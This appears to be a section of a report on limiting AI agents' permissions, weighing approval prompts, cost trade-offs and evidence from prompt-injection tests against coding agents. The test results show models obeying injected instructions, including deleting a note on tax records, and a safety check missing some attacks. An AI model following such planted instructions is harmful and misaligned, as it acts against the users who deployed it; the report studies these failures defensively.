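### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval requests after seeing many of them. In the March post, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything, though a plan may give them more to disagree with than a single command does.

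An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behavior it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

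The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, low stakes alone do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout. Human review added little to auto mode. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

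So an operator should ask for approval rarely and give the approver enough information to decide. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend that a prompt show the operation, its arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The approver should be able to approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. The researchers say it is an open question how many prompts are too many.

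### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose the support agent does 10,000 tasks a month, and each saves the company $2 compared with having a person do it. A breach would cost $500,000. These figures are invented, but they show how to compare lost work with reduced risk. A restriction pays for itself if:

reduction in monthly breach probability × cost of a breach > tasks lost per month × value of a task

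Dividing the monthly cost by $500,000 gives the smallest reduction that would justify each change.

| Change | Tasks lost | Monthly cost | Break-even reduction in monthly breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove *f* | 35% | $7,000 | 1.4 percentage points |
| Remove *e* and *p* | 25% | $5,000 | 1.0 percentage point |
| Limit email to listed addresses and publishing to staff | 7% | $1,400 | 0.28 percentage points |

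The operator only needs to know whether the probability of a breach is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. A monthly probability of 1% amounts to about 11% a year, and 0.28% to about 3% a year. An operator who thinks the probability of a breach is above 3% a year should at least limit the recipients, provided the limits close the paths.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. They would be a tenth as high if a breach cost $5 million, and ten times as high if each task were worth $20.

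The same method can help the operator choose between two repairs. Removing *f* costs $2,000 a month more than removing *e* and *p*. In the basic model, both repairs close every path, so the extra spending has no benefit. But if the web reader may be able to send data out, removing *e* and *p* would leave open a path that removing *f* closes. Removing *f* is then worth the extra cost if an attacker has more than a 0.4% chance per month of using that path.

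Approval looks much cheaper than either. If the agent needs approval only for messages and pages outside the recipient limits, a person makes 700 decisions a month. At 30 seconds each and $60 an hour, these decisions cost $350 a month. If the approver stopped every attack, approval would break even if the monthly probability of a breach were 0.07%.

The result changes if the approver is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of attacks. The checks are then worthwhile only if the monthly probability is above about 0.51%. Recipient limits are worthwhile above 0.28%, and beyond that point they always save more than the checks. If the approver caught 90% of attacks, the checks would be the better choice until the probability reached about 2.1%. The choice therefore depends mainly on how carefully people read the requests, which an operator can test by inserting a few fake ones.

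### The case for closing every path

The calculation can mislead an operator who closes only some of the paths, because attackers can switch to the others. Removing only *e* would prevent 20% of the support agent's tasks, a loss of $4,000 a month, but an attacker could still have the agent publish the customer list, so the breach probability might hardly fall. Closing half of the paths may still prevent a good share of accidental leaks, because an agent that leaks data by mistake doesn't look for another route.

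Attackers can also try repeatedly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 77% chance of getting at least one past the check. Real attempts are rarely independent, and Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. But an attacker can't use a permission the agent doesn't hold, however many times they try.

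Some harms can't be reversed. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a customer list emailed to a stranger. Even detection within minutes wouldn't help much with a leak that takes seconds, and most companies are slower. In a survey covered in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, only 32% could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, and 55% needed hours and manual work. The break-even formula also gives one loss of $500,000 the same weight as 500 losses of $1,000. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should be willing to give up more usefulness than the formula would justify.

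Finally, nobody knows how likely an unsafe path is to be exploited. The surveys don't provide this probability, and a rate from a benchmark of known attacks may not apply to new ones. An operator who closes every path doesn't need an estimate, but the guarantee holds only if the model of the tools is accurate.

Both vendors apply this reasoning to some actions. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, blocks agents from many high-privilege roles, and even administrators can't consent to an exception. Auto mode should never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Microsoft's block is stronger because auto mode relies on a language model to detect forbidden actions.

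### The case for leaving some paths open

Work is also lost when an agent does nothing. Among business customers that had adopted auto mode, Anthropic found that its users completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. This suggests that waiting for approval holds back a lot of work. But these users chose auto mode themselves and may already have been more productive, so the missing approval prompts may not explain the whole difference.

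The evidence that users work around strict rules is stronger. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, so they allowed almost any action. Sixty-two percent of users had switched off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

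A stricter setting can therefore be less safe in practice. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the sample contained only flagged sessions and users chose their own settings.

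Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer at a company where engineers hated the permission prompts but the security and legal teams thought switching them off was too dangerous. Kai built a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to a person, then dropped it when auto mode appeared. Kai now uses auto mode for all coding work, but checks each step when the agent reviews other people's code, because mistakes there would affect colleagues who hadn't agreed to the risk.

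All of this evidence is about prompts, which users can click past. When an administrator removes a permission, users can't get around it that way, but they may switch to an agent the company doesn't control. Surapani and colleagues expect this wherever the approved route is harder than the unapproved one. Their review doesn't analyze such incentives in depth, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's usage data. Competition adds to the pressure, and in the Economist Enterprise study, 90% of respondents said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate them.

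Supporters of tolerance can also point out that current models resist many attacks without help. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in Claude Code. None succeeded in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off. But the attacks were optimized against an older model, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. Other models did worse. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. Yao and colleagues also tested five cheaper models on an injected instruction to delete a note about tax records. One never followed the instruction, but the other four deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs.

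The two positions are easier to reconcile if the operator considers each forbidden outcome separately. The evidence for closing every path is strongest for harms that an attacker would seek and nobody could undo. The evidence for tolerance comes mostly from coding, where developers can usually reverse a bad change. For the support agent, leaking the customer list is a harm of the first kind, so the operator should close every path to it. A false notice on the company's website may be tolerable if staff would see it quickly and could take it down. The solver can treat the leak as forbidden and assign a penalty to the false notice.

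### Measuring both sides together

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 studies and other sources on how to authorize agents' actions. They argue that the field lacks agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems, and propose measuring more than the share of attacks prevented:

- false denials, meaning legitimate actions that the system refuses
- the burden on users, such as the number of approvals
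- the delay that each check adds
- whether the system works with a company's existing access controls
- whether it preserves a complete record of what happened

They emphasize false denials because, they say, studies almost always leave them out. They want every evaluation to report both false denials and prevented attacks for the same realistic workflows. Several systems in the previous sections already have such results, but with different tasks and measures, so an operator can't easily compare them.

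Delay also matters more for agents than for ordinary software. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checking whether an action fits its task may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds per check, a workflow with 300 tool calls would take an extra minute. An operator might skip the check for calls that look harmless, but an attacker could then try to make a dangerous call look harmless.

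A proposed benchmark, not yet built, would include five test scenarios. In one, an agent writes a report to a folder it is allowed to use, then tries to write somewhere else. The test checks whether the system allows the first write and blocks the second. The main result would be a curve showing how much usefulness is lost at each level of security, instead of a single score.

Surapani and colleagues also turn the scenarios into a checklist for companies about to deploy an agent. One question is whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. They think most companies can't yet answer it satisfactorily. The question should also cover larger combinations, since the support agent's leak requires three permissions.
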